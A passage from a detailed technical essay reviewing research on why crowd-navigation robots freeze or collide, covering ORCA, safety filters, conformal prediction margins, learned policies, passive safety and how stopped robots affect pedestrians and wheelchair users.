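where $v_i(u)$ is how far velocity $u$ falls on the wrong side of neighbour $i$'s line. This works much like a slack variable with a very high price, except that ORCA looks only at the largest violation and not at the sum. If a gap between two people is too narrow, the sum may come out the same whether the robot crowds one of them or both equally. ORCA's rule spreads the intrusion evenly.

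In the earlier example with one person approaching from in front and another from behind, a robot that stands still violates both requirements by 7.5 centimetres per second. Moving directly sideways violates them by the same amount, so the fallback rates the two options equally, even though a robot that stands still is hit by both people and one that sidesteps quickly enough avoids them. People are rarely lined up so perfectly, and if both are slightly to the robot's left, the fallback will send it to the right.

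The fallback always returns a velocity, but it can be close to zero when people press in from all sides, which may be why ORCA still freezes in practice. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) reports that in dense crowds there is often no collision-free velocity, and that ORCA remained very safe in the paper's simulations but frequently got stuck.

### Why a safety filter can stall

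Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For a person standing still, $h$ could be the robot's distance from them minus a required clearance of one metre. The filter limits how fast $h$ may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

With α set to 1 per second, a robot half a metre outside the clearance may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. At 10 centimetres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second, so the robot slows smoothly and never enters the clearance.

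The filter picks the command closest to the planner's that meets this limit. Suppose a man is standing directly between the robot and its goal, and the planner keeps outputting a command of one metre per second straight ahead. The filter reduces the forward speed but adds no sideways movement, because that would take the command further from the planner's. The robot slows to a standstill in front of him, even if there is open floor on both sides.

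A slack variable doesn't solve this. The filter now minimises

$$\|u-u_{\text{planner}}\|^2+\rho s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge-\alpha h-s.$$

With ρ at 10, the robot still stops in front of the man, but 10 centimetres inside the clearance. Slack helps when he walks towards the robot faster than it can back away, since the filter would otherwise have no command to give. To get past someone standing still, the robot needs a planner that chooses a side.

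### Margins based on past errors

The margins in the risk table assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve. *Conformal prediction* instead sets the margins from the forecaster's past errors. To cover 95% of cases, an engineer could collect 99 past errors and take the 95th smallest. If that is 60 centimetres, the robot stays more than 60 centimetres from each predicted position. A new error has at least a 95% chance of being 60 centimetres or less, provided that it comes from the same conditions as the old ones.

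People may break that condition by behaving differently when a robot is present. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, point out that errors recorded in a crowd without a robot may give the wrong margins for one with a robot. Their method recalculates the margins as the robot drives:

1. The planner makes a plan with no extra margin.
2. A simulator works out how the crowd might react to that plan, over several random runs.
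3. The program measures how far the forecasts were from the simulated movements, and sets the margins from those errors.
4. The planner makes a new plan with these margins. It can repeat the last three steps until the plan and margins settle.

The method relies on the simulated people reacting as real ones would. Huang and colleagues used ORCA to move the people in both the method's simulator and their tests, so the tests don't show what happens if real people react differently.

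Their guarantee also requires dividing the allowed risk among people and time steps. If each margin fails with probability $\alpha$, the chance of avoiding everyone throughout a plan is at least $1-\alpha N T$, for $N$ people and $T$ time steps. This bound holds only if the margins and plan have settled and a permitted path exists. The main tests used an $\alpha$ of 5%, ten people and five steps, so the lower bound was −150%, which provides no guarantee. A 95% guarantee would need an $\alpha$ of 0.1%, and therefore larger margins and at least 999 recorded errors for each time step.

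The results are much better than the guarantee. The table shows 100 simulated cases for three ways of setting the margins, with the robot replanning at every step. "Forecasts covered" is the share of forecasts in which the person stayed within the margins throughout.

| Source of the margins | Reached the goal without a collision | Forecasts covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds without a robot | 100% | 82% | 11.3 s |
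| Recent errors during the run | 96% | 96% | 13.0 s |
| Simulated reactions to the plan | 97% | 90% | 11.3 s |

The margins calculated from crowds without a robot covered the fewest forecasts, as Huang and colleagues expected, but the robot using them succeeded most often. The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance. Still, there is no evidence here that covering more forecasts prevented collisions, perhaps because the simulated people were also avoiding the robot.

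Large margins can also leave the planner with no permitted path. The program then uses the last plan that worked, but Huang and colleagues say the guarantee no longer holds if this continues for more than five steps, or 1.25 seconds.

### Planning first, checking afterwards

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, use conformal margins without making them hard constraints in the planner. Their method separates finding a plan from checking it:

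1. The planner treats the margins as soft constraints, so it always produces a plan.
2. A separate test checks whether the whole plan stays outside the margins.
3. If the plan fails, the program tests a short list of alternatives, such as holding position, slowing down, or braking while turning.
4. If none of these passes, the robot brakes anyway, and the program records that it had no certified action.

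The program also updates the margins as it sees how wrong its forecasts were. If too many errors fall outside, the margins grow.

Guo and colleagues ran ten trials for each combination of crowd type and number of people, in a simulated area of 10 by 10 metres. The table shows in how many trials the robot reached its goal in time, followed by how many trials included a collision.

| Direction of the crowd | 4 people | 8 people | 12 people |
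|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the robot | 10, 0 | 9, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Across its path | 10, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 1 |
| Mixed | 10, 0 | 10, 1 | 8, 0 |

Altogether, the robot finished 83 of 90 trials and collided in two. A comparison planner that used another form of adaptive conformal margins finished none of its trials against a crowd of eight. Its margins grew so large that most runs timed out.

These are good results, but the crowds were sparse. Twelve people in 100 square metres is a density of 0.12 people per square metre, less than a third of the level that Trautman's drivers found manageable. Ten trials is also a very small sample, since a robot that collides in a quarter of its runs will still get through ten without a collision about one time in 18. In separate tests with eight people moving in mixed directions, the robot using the same method collided in 20% of trials, compared with 10% in the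 table. Guo and colleagues also ran the method on a four-legged robot, but don't give collision or completion rates for those trials.

They also compared three levels of strictness with eight people. The strictest used very high penalties in place of truly hard constraints.

| Version | Average time | Average path | Closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high penalties | 46.8 s | 19.0 m | 0.65 m |
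| Soft constraints, no check | 26.8 s | 13.4 m | 0.52 m |
| Soft constraints, then check | 28.8 s | 13.9 m | 0.56 m |

Loosening the constraints saved 20 seconds and brought the robot 13 centimetres closer to people. The check restored 4 of those centimetres but added two seconds. If each average comes from only ten trials, as in the main tests, the 4-centimetre difference could be due to chance.

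The guarantee doesn't depend on a model of how people react, because the program learns from errors made with the robot present. It limits the share of time steps in which the robot comes too close to somebody:

$$\text{share too close}\;\le\;\delta+r_T+\text{share with a missed person or no certified action}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the target error rate, and $r_T$ is an allowance that shrinks slowly as the number of steps, $T$, grows. If $C_{\text{sat}}$, the setting that controls the allowance, is 1, the allowance is still about 11 percentage points after a million steps.

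The last term means that freezing weakens the guarantee. If the robot has no certified action for 30% of its journey, the limit rises by 30 percentage points. Because the limit is an average, it doesn't protect anyone at a particular moment. At ten steps a second, a 5% target allows 30 bad steps a minute, which could all come in the same three seconds, when somebody reacts in a way that isn't in the forecaster's data. The robot can then bring the average back down by taking safe steps in an empty corridor.

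### Who sets the accepted risk?

In all of this work, the researchers chose the limits themselves, and the limits measure different things, so a hospital manager couldn't use them to tell which robot was the most cautious. Du Toit and Burdick's 1% limit applies to each person at each step. Huang and colleagues' 5% is the chance that a forecast is off by more than its margin, which may not lead to a collision. The reactive planner in the cafeteria accepted a 30% collision probability for each speed it tested, but looked only half a second ahead.

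A planner that only weighs penalties also accepts some level of risk, even if nobody has written it down. If the penalty is 100 for a collision and 1 for each minute of delay, the robot will take up to a 1% chance of a collision to save a minute. The hospital gets most of the benefit of faster deliveries, while patients and visitors bear most of the risk. I would want the hospital to choose the limit openly, with some say for the people who use its corridors, rather than leave it to whoever tunes the software.

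Choosing well requires knowing how often the same planner collides and how often it halts at several settings. The studies above don't provide this. Guo and colleagues come closest, but they compared three levels of strictness by time and distance, not by collisions or halts. Huang and colleagues kept the failure probability at 5% throughout, and Du Toit and Burdick kept it at 1%.

Such a study would be easy to design but slow to run with real people. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs at each setting to reliably tell a collision rate of 1% from one of 2%. Trautman's 488 cafeteria runs took about three months.

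## Do learned policies freeze less?

The planners described so far choose movements using an engineer-written safety test or cost function. A learned policy is a neural network that turns the robot's observations into a command, and it is usually trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. It has no feasible set that could be empty, but it will still freeze if standing still earned the highest reward in training.

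In simulation, several learned policies hardly ever freeze. Many of them collide instead, and there is very little evidence from real crowds.

### When standing still scores best

Suppose a robot is waiting in front of a crowd. It earns $G$ points for reaching its goal, loses $C$ points for a collision and loses $T$ points if it runs out of time. If it goes through the crowd, the probability of a collision is $p$, so its expected score is $(1-p)G - pC$. If it waits until time runs out, its score is $-T$. Going is better only if

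$$p < \frac{G+T}{G+C}.$$

| Goal | Collision | Timeout | Highest collision risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | −50 | −50 | 100% |
| +50 | −50 | 0 | 50% |
| +50 | −500 | −50 | 18% |
| +50 | −500 | 0 | 9% |

If the crowd poses a 20% risk, the best policy is to move under the first two sets of rewards and stand still under the other two.

Freezing is more likely early in training, because an untrained robot bumps into people almost every time it moves. If its risk of collision is 60%, standing still is best even under the second set of rewards. A robot that stands still also doesn't gather the experience it needs to learn how to avoid people.

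Engineers therefore add small rewards along the way. *DenseCAvoid* (2020), which aimed to reduce freezing, gives 20 points for reaching the goal, takes away 20 for a collision and adds 2.5 for each metre of progress. The robot is then rewarded for moving towards the goal even if it has never reached it.

Small rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. One reward in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) gives 0.1 points for every step without a collision and takes away 10 for a collision. A robot that could park in a quiet corner would earn points indefinitely. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discourages freezing by rewarding any driving or turning, including spinning on the spot.

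Most training also discounts later rewards, so they count for less than immediate ones. This can make a robot put off moving. The walking robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) received small penalties for effort as it walked and its main reward at the end. Later penalties also counted for less, which favored delay, so the developers added a penalty for waiting far from the target.

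A heavier collision penalty doesn't reliably make a robot keep further away from obstacles. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), raising the penalty 25-fold and 50-fold didn't reproduce the effect of a reward that pushes the robot away from obstacles as it approaches them. According to the paper, a very large penalty could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

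### A robot that almost never times out

The first row of the table comes from *TASC*, in which Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a commercial service robot. The policy gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision or a timeout. They tested it in 30,000 simulated episodes, in a 10 by 10 metre room where people kept crossing near the middle.

The robot timed out in fewer than 0.5% of episodes, whether the room held five, seven or ten people. But it collided with a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five people and 17.4% with ten. Ten people in that room is only 0.1 people per square metre.

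Malmir and colleagues think the two results probably have the same cause, which is that the reward for moving and the heavy timeout penalty make waiting unattractive. The reward for moving probably matters more during most of a trip. Training discounts rewards by 0.5% per step, at 60 steps a second, so at the start of an episode a 50-point penalty 20 seconds away counts for only about 0.12 points. Driving straight towards the goal at full speed earns about 1.65 points every second.

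The robot also gained little by waiting, because the simulated people steered around it but didn't slow down for it, and often walked into it when it stopped. Malmir and colleagues say a temporary stop would be the safer failure among real people, so engineers shouldn't treat the low timeout rate as a target.

### Unfrozen but lost

A robot with a learned policy can freeze less and still fail to reach its goal. In 2018, Fan and colleagues replaced the dynamic window approach with a learned policy in a simulated supermarket full of people. The robot froze in 10% of runs, down from 82%, but it reached its goal in only 4% because it lost track of its position in 86%. When they added a method for finding its position again, the robot froze in 12% of runs, got lost in 20% and reached its goal in 68%.

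Each run could have only one outcome, so a robot that got lost early couldn't also count as frozen later. The fall from 82% to 10% may therefore exaggerate how much the policy improved the robot's movement. Fan and colleagues also demonstrated the full system in a real canteen at mealtime, but they gave no failure rates for it.

### Crowds denser than in training

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of learned policies with ORCA in dense crowds. They simulated a three-metre square arena, trained their policy with 11 to 16 pedestrians, and tested it with up to 21, or 2.3 people per square metre. They ran 500 test episodes for each method and crowd size.

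One of the two unusual features of their policy is how it represents the crowd. The program lists the nearest people in order of distance, up to a fixed number, and adds a few summary figures, such as how many people are within a certain radius. The list stays the same size however many people are in the arena.

The other is *reward shaping*, which adds a reward at each step for improving the robot's situation:

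$$r = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad \Phi = -\,w\,d_{\text{goal}} - \eta(n)\,c_{\text{people}}.$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The score $\Phi$ falls as the robot gets farther from its goal (larger $d_{\text{goal}}$) or closer to people (larger $c_{\text{people}}$). Apart from the effect of the discount, the robot gains nothing by moving back and forth, because returning cancels any gain.

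The factor $\eta(n)$ reduces the weight on closeness to people when many are nearby. Without it, ten neighbours could count about ten times as much as one, and progress towards the goal would hardly affect the score.

The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
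| Full policy | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 86.4 |
| Same policy without shaping | 95.8 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 79.6 |
| Recurrent policy (LSTM-RL) | 91.2 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| ORCA with perfect positions | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 74.8 |
| DS-RNN | 43.6 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 12.0 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 9.8 |

Much of the policy's success comes from how it represents the crowd. Without shaping, it still succeeded in 79.6% of episodes with 21 people, more often than ORCA. The full policy scored 6.8 points higher, but results varied so much between the five random seeds that the difference could be due to chance.

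Removing the limit on the number of listed people had a far larger effect. With 17 people, one more than in training, success fell to 25.4%, and with 21 it fell to 2.0%. The extra people filled list entries that had always been blank during training, and the network had never learned to use those entries.

The large lead over SARL and DS-RNN, two older learned policies, is weak evidence about freezing. Both failed in more than half of episodes even with 11 people, and Zhang and colleagues link these failures to high collision rates as well as freezing. SARL's developers reported 100% success with five pedestrians, so its score depends heavily on the test and the training.

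### Did the policy trade halts for collisions?

Zhang and colleagues report that their policy had a freezing rate below 1% and reached the goal in more than 99% of episodes. With 21 people, only 86.4% of episodes were free of collisions, so in about one episode in eight the robot hit somebody and still reached its goal.

ORCA failed in about 25% of episodes with 21 people. Zhang and colleagues describe ORCA as safe but prone to getting stuck, which suggests that most of these failures were halts. If at least half were, ORCA hit people at most slightly more often than the learned policy did. The main score counts a halt and a collision as equally bad, so a policy can score higher by replacing many halts with a smaller number of collisions, even though a hospital might well prefer the halts.

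The test is also very different from crossing a cafeteria. The pedestrians follow fixed rules, and the arena is so small that two random points in it are about 1.6 metres apart on average. The policy may have learned to get past a few nearby pedestrians without learning to find a route through a larger crowd.

### What happens when people don't react?

Some researchers make the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians so that it doesn't learn to push through, as in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) and *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026). But a robot trained this way never sees anyone make room for it, so it has no more reason to expect cooperation than a noncooperative planner does.

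*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods in two settings. In one, ORCA controlled the pedestrians, who reacted to the robot. In the other, the pedestrians replayed recorded walks and ignored it. The HiCrowd method uses a learned policy to pick a point that lets the robot join a group going its way, and model predictive control, a conventional planning method, to drive towards that point. The table shows results from 500 episodes for each method in each setting.

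| Method | Collisions, people react | Collisions, people don't react | Timeouts, people don't react | Steps at zero speed, people don't react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0.1% |
| HiCrowd's controller alone | 0% | 9% | 15% | 5.6% |
| CrowdAttn (learned) | 0% | 44% | 1% | 0.5% |
| ORCA | 0% | 26% | 13% | 4.4% |
| SARL (learned) | 0% | 71% | 5% | 1.4% |

When pedestrians didn't react to the robot, the two fully learned policies froze less than ORCA but collided much more. There were no collisions when pedestrians did react, so a test with only cooperative pedestrians would not have shown the difference in collisions.

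HiCrowd is better evidence that learning can reduce freezing with little increase in collisions. Adding the learned policy to the controller eliminated timeouts. Collisions rose from 9% to 12%, but that could be due to chance. The learned policy chooses whom to follow, while the controller still keeps the robot away from people. Following a group also works even if no one makes way for the robot, because the people ahead have already opened a path.

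### How to count a freeze

Researchers usually measure freezing in three ways, and each can give the wrong impression.

The *freezing rate* is the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is below a low threshold. Zhu and colleagues count only steps at zero speed. With reacting pedestrians, ORCA stood still in 1.3% of steps but timed out in 23% of episodes. Its average path was 40 metres long, compared with 19 for HiCrowd, so it apparently took long detours. A robot can therefore have a low freezing rate while wandering around the edge of the room. A collision can also lower the rate by ending the episode before the robot gets stuck.

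Counting *timeouts* catches long detours, but the result depends on the time limit. Malmir and colleagues allowed 20 seconds for trips of about six metres, while Zhu and colleagues allowed three times as long as a straight trip would take. This measure can also count a slow robot that never stops as frozen, and it leaves out a robot that freezes for ten seconds but still arrives on time.

Leaving timeouts out is worse, because a method can then look excellent just by avoiding collisions. In *SRL-MPC* (2026), a method called AVOCADO avoided collisions but often ran out of time in dense scenes, and it succeeded in only 11% of episodes with 25 robots.

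*Time to goal* is usually an average over successful episodes only, as in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) and *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026). A robot that finishes the 50 easiest of 100 trips in an average of 20 seconds and freezes on the rest therefore has a better time to goal than a robot that finishes all 100 in an average of 30 seconds.

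None of these measures distinguishes a correct stop from a freeze. Researchers could check a sample of halts by hand, or with a planner that can predict exactly how the simulated people will react. At the least, they should report collisions, timeouts and the freezing rate for the same episodes.

### Letting a vision-language model choose the path

A *vision-language model* is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. It can recognise situations that a map of obstacles doesn't show, such as two people taking a photograph. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, used one to guide a four-legged robot. Their system works in four steps:

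1. It predicts people's movements for the next 2.4 seconds and marks the places they are likely to occupy on a map.
2. An ordinary path planner finds several routes that avoid those places, and the program keeps three to six distinct ones.
3. The program draws the routes on the camera image, and the vision-language model picks the one that best fits social conventions.
4. A modified version of ORCA drives the robot along the current route closest to that choice.

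They compared the system with five other methods in four staged scenes, with three trials of each. In one scene, two people walked along talking while a third walked alone, and the robot was supposed to stay out of the gap between the talkers. The table gives average times in seconds. If a robot hadn't arrived after 90 seconds, they recorded its time as 90.

| Method | Time to goal | Time within 25 cm of someone | Time between the talkers |
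|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' system | 28.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSON | 38.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| ViNT | 47.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| G-MPC | 68.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| CrowdAttn | 90 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| VLM-Social-Nav | 90 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

CrowdAttn and VLM-Social-Nav never came between the talkers, but they never reached the goal either. A robot can therefore get a perfect score for not intruding on a conversation by failing to get past it. VLM-Social-Nav also uses a vision-language model, but to choose the next movement instead of a whole route. In one scene, it stopped and turned in front of a pedestrian, blocking their way. In another, it kept turning right until it got stuck in front of an obstacle.

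CrowdAttn's results also depend heavily on the test. When Zhu and colleagues ran it among simulated people who ignored the robot, it collided in 44% of episodes and timed out in 1%. In Fang and colleagues' tests, it timed out in three of the four scenes and hit a ladder in the fourth.

Fang and colleagues' system did well, but its vision-language model can't choose a route that the path planner has ruled out. If predicted movements block the whole corridor, it has no routes to choose from. Predicting further ahead reduced the share of routes that cut through a group from 39% to 9%, but it also left fewer routes available. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the system may discard the best route before the model can choose it, which can lead to overly cautious detours. They also designed the system for low to moderate crowd densities, and in their tests people stood or walked where they were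 told.

### Learned policies among real visitors

Zhu and colleagues tested HiCrowd in a science museum during a holiday, where the robot crossed a wide, busy area 20 times. It often had about ten people around it, and the team saw no collisions or freezing.

These people were ordinary visitors, which makes the trial more realistic than most. But a member of the team had to hold the robot's handle, because the robot drove itself only while somebody was touching it. Visitors may have made way for that person, just as pedestrians in Lausanne may have made way for Qolo's rider. The team also didn't run another planner in the same crowd. And 20 trips is a small sample. A robot that fails on one trip in ten would still complete 20 in a row about one time in eight.

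In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot with a fully learned policy drove through an exhibition venue and reached its goal without colliding with anything as visitors crossed its path. The paper presents this run as a check that the policy works with real sensors, not as evidence that it outperforms other methods. Malmir and colleagues also tested their policy on a real robot, but with virtual pedestrians, and the robot couldn't detect the real people in the room.

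## Is a stopped robot a safe robot?

Most of the planners described so far halt the robot when they find no better option, and Malmir and colleagues thought a temporary stop would be a safer failure among real people than a collision. Engineers can also prove something about a halted robot in a crowd, which they can rarely do for a moving one. But the proof covers only the robot's speed if somebody hits it. Whether anybody does depends on the people nearby and where the robot has stopped.

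### What engineers can prove about a halt

A stopped robot adds no energy to a collision. A woman walking at 1.3 metres per second and a robot moving towards her at 1 metre per second collide at 2.3 metres per second. If the robot has stopped, they collide at 1.3 metres per second, with about a third of the energy.

A halt is also much easier to check than a journey. In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) gave this name to states from which a robot will eventually hit something, whatever it does next. A car is in such a state when it is still some metres from a wall but going too fast to stop or turn. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) argues that to be certain of avoiding these states among moving objects, a robot must reason over an infinite time, or at least until it reaches its goal, because a collision may lie just beyond any shorter horizon.

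Nobody can forecast people's movements that far ahead. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) considers a planner that allows for every movement a person could make. The area the person might occupy keeps growing until it covers the whole floor. In a room of 10 by 10 metres, somebody who can move at two metres per second could be anywhere after about seven seconds. Every state, including standing still, then counts as an inevitable collision state, so a planner that requires proof that no collision will occur will never find a plan.

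Fraichard's advice is to "guarantee less". *Passive safety* is the guarantee that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. To provide it, the planner needs to look ahead only as far as the end of its own braking. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, built a planner that does this in four steps:

1. It lists some commands for the next time step. The list always includes the next part of a braking manoeuvre that the planner has already checked.
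2. It works out where each command would take the robot. It assumes that everything it sees, and anything that might be out of view, could move in any direction up to a top speed.
3. It strikes out a command if something could hit the robot while it is still moving, either during the step or while it brakes afterwards.
4. It picks one of the commands that are left.

This list always has at least one entry, because the braking manoeuvre passed the test one step earlier. Once the robot is at rest, staying at rest always passes too. The simple planner in Trautman's cafeteria lacked this guarantee, so it could tell the robot to halt even when halting had just failed the planner's collision test.

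Bouraine and colleagues also prove that if every moving thing in a place is passively safe, there will be no collisions. In any collision at least one party is moving, and something passively safe is never moving when it collides.

### Who does the avoiding?

People don't run this planner. Fraichard thinks it reasonable to assume that they also try to avoid collisions, and they usually do, but then much of the safety comes from them. He made this point in 2007 about the museum guide robots RHINO and MINERVA, whose software treated moving people as stationary. He conjectured that these robots avoided collisions only because visitors kept out of their way, and that the robots might have hit someone in a crowd of blind people.

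In one simulation by Bouraine and colleagues, a robot is between a fixed obstacle and a moving one that is approaching the robot. The robot slows down, stops, backs away until it is close to the fixed obstacle, and stops again. Seven seconds into the run, the moving obstacle hits it. The safety guarantee still holds, because it requires only that the robot be at rest when a collision happens.

A robot that never moves also satisfies the guarantee of passive safety. Because the easiest way to satisfy it is to brake and stay still, Bouraine and colleagues had to make their program prefer commands that kept the robot moving.

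Nor can a moving robot become a stopped one immediately. Fraichard's formula for the distance a robot needs to stop is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its strongest deceleration. If a person is walking towards it at speed $v_b$ and won't give way, the robot has to stop and then back away at least as fast as they are walking, which takes a gap of

$$\frac{(v+v_b)^2}{2a}.$$

Passive safety requires less distance than this, because the robot only has to stop by the time the person reaches it. The table shows the three distances for a person walking at 1.3 metres per second and a robot that brakes, and speeds up in reverse, at one metre per second squared.

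| Robot's speed | To stop before a wall | To be at rest when the person arrives | To avoid the person altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.4 m | 1.3 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.8 m | 2.6 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.0 m | 4.6 m | 5.4 m |

If an engineer tests a robot's brakes against a wall to find how far away it must start braking, the result will be much too short for a corridor where people are moving. According to Fraichard, the automated vehicles that carried goods round factories and ports had roughly this fault. They stopped for an unexpected object on the route but didn't allow for its movement, so there were collisions.

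If a robot travelling at one metre per second starts to brake when the woman is 1.8 metres away, it stops just as she reaches it, which gives her no time to react. A stricter standard, *passive friendly safety*, also requires that the other party have enough time to stop or step aside. If she takes a second to react once the robot is still, and then half a metre to stop, the robot has to start braking when she is 3.6 metres away. It will seldom have that much room in a crowd, so the stricter standard may bring back the freezing that passive safety was meant to make tolerable.

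People walking behind a robot expect it to keep moving. Suppose a man is following half a metre behind a robot, both at one metre per second. The robot brakes at two metres per second squared and stops within 25 centimetres. If the man takes 0.7 seconds to react, he is five centimetres from the robot before he begins to slow down. A gentler stop would give him more time but would bring the robot closer to anyone in front of it.

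### The place of the stop

Suppose a delivery robot 60 centimetres wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.5 metres wide. It leaves 45 centimetres on each side, so most people on foot can turn sideways and get past, but a wheelchair 65 centimetres wide can't. If the robot stops against the wall instead, it leaves 90 centimetres on one side and the wheelchair can pass. Both stops are equally safe by the definition above.

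Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described an encounter of this kind in Pittsburgh in 2019. By her account, a delivery robot was blocking the dropped kerb she needed to get off the road, and she was still in the road when the traffic lights changed. The robot hadn't touched her, so a log of collisions would not have included the incident. There seems to be no public count of how often delivery robots stop in the way of wheelchair users, so it is hard to say whether cases like hers are rare.

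*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (Zhou, Hunt and Bode, 2026) compared stopping with other ways of yielding in a simulated emergency. One at a time, 56 people walked down a 2.2-metre-wide corridor with four robots in it, in a virtual hotel where a fire alarm was ringing. For half the participants, the corridor walls had niches just large enough for a robot. Everyone encountered all four robot behaviours and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4.

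| What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pulled over to the wall, or into a niche if there was one | 1.29 |
| Moved along the wall in a line with the evacuation | 2.25 |
| Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Drove down the middle of the corridor to the exit | 3.55 |

Participants disliked robots that stopped where they were without making room. They can't have objected to stationary robots as such, because the robots that came first also ended up standing still. At the closest point, the robots that pulled over were an average of 1.66 metres from the participant when niches were available, compared with 0.81 metres without niches.

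Even so, stopping beat driving down the middle of the corridor. Part of the gap may come from the simulation, which made every robot halve its speed within five metres of the participant and stop within 1.5 metres, so a robot in the middle could end up blocking the way. The participants were also adults under 35 looking at a screen, and none was in a crowd. Zhou and colleagues expect that real motors and a real chance of being hit could change people's reactions.

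Some older evidence suggests that a robot that has to cross a stream of people may disturb them less by moving slowly than by hurrying out of the way. In *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* (Chen, Jiang and Guo, 2018), a robot moved across a corridor while people walked along it towards the exit. People walked more slowly when the robot was there, and the faster it moved, the more they slowed down.

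### Can people tell what a stopped robot will do?

People can usually tell why someone is standing still in a corridor. The person may be looking at a phone or waiting for someone, and can signal others to go ahead with a glance or a nod. In the cafeteria, Trautman found that people had difficulty interpreting his robot when it stopped completely, so he kept it rotating.

*Walking with Robots* (2026), a video analysis of robots in transit spaces, calls this the "halting problem". In one scene, a robot crossing in front of some pedestrians stops directly in their path, though it would have been out of their way by the time they arrived if it had kept going. The pedestrians can't tell whether to wait for it or go first, and one group walks around it to the left and another to the right. In another scene, a robot stops in front of a gate just as passengers are coming through. It doesn't block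 the gate, but they all have to walk around the robot.

The first of these stops caused the conflict it was presumably meant to prevent. People adjust their paths to where they expect others to be. If they have already adjusted for the robot to keep moving and it suddenly halts, their adjustment is wrong.

Similar things happened at the University of Texas at Austin, where several robots drove around the computer science department. *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions* reports that the most common problem was a person and a robot stopping face to face in a hallway when they should have passed each other. Sometimes the robot then took another route. This is a failure to coordinate rather than freezing, but a robot that halts whenever it is unsure will often end up in this situation.

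A robot could signal that it is giving way. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied such signals in spaces too narrow for two to pass, and Zhou and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the signals make a robot easier to understand and more comfortable to be near. But a separate safety system often triggers the halt. *But where are you going*, a paper on how robots should move in workplaces and other shared spaces, points out that an emergency stop typically overrides any considerate motion the designers had planned. The robot then communicates least when people most need to know what it is doing.

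Passers-by can also help a stuck robot if they know it needs help. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) tested a kind of peephole that showed people in the street what a robot was uncertain about. The paper presents this as promising, but describes bystanders as having no obligation to the robot. A delivery company that relies on them is using their time without paying them.

### The survey in which stopping came out best

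The evidence that people like robots to stop comes largely from a web survey in *Considering the bystander's perspective for indirect human-robot interaction* (Tsui, Desai and Yanco, 2010), a two-page conference paper. In the survey, which *Look Further* quotes, people rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behaviour. But they were watching clips of robots passing somebody else, so a stop did not delay them.

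*Look Further* then tested stopping in person, with different results. In a pilot study, ten people met a robot in a straight corridor. The robot either stopped six, eight or ten metres away, drove along one side throughout, or moved from the middle to the side. Participants generally rated stopping the lowest.

In the main study, 42 employees of the company that built the robot walked past it in a mock-up hallway. This time it stopped only within 1.2 metres of them. They rated it significantly safer and smoother when it moved aside from eight metres away. One disliked the complete stop because "it also kind of stops me".

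Stopping did compare well with moving aside on politeness. The paper's abstract reports that moving aside early was significantly better than stopping on all three measures, but its results section reports a significant advantage in politeness only over slowing down and keeping a constant speed. People may well find a stopped robot polite and still prefer one that gets out of the way. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of moving aside from the effect of reacting early, because the robot that moved aside reacted nearly seven metres earlier than the one that stopped. At a blind corner, where the robot couldn't react early, no behaviour was clearly better than the others, and some participants didn't notice that the robot had stopped.

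### The San Francisco blackout

The clearest case of harmless-looking stops adding up to a serious problem involved cars. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, when around 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city's total, had no electricity. Traffic lights also went dark.

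Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, and they mostly did. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is presumably the number of crossings rather than of separate junctions.

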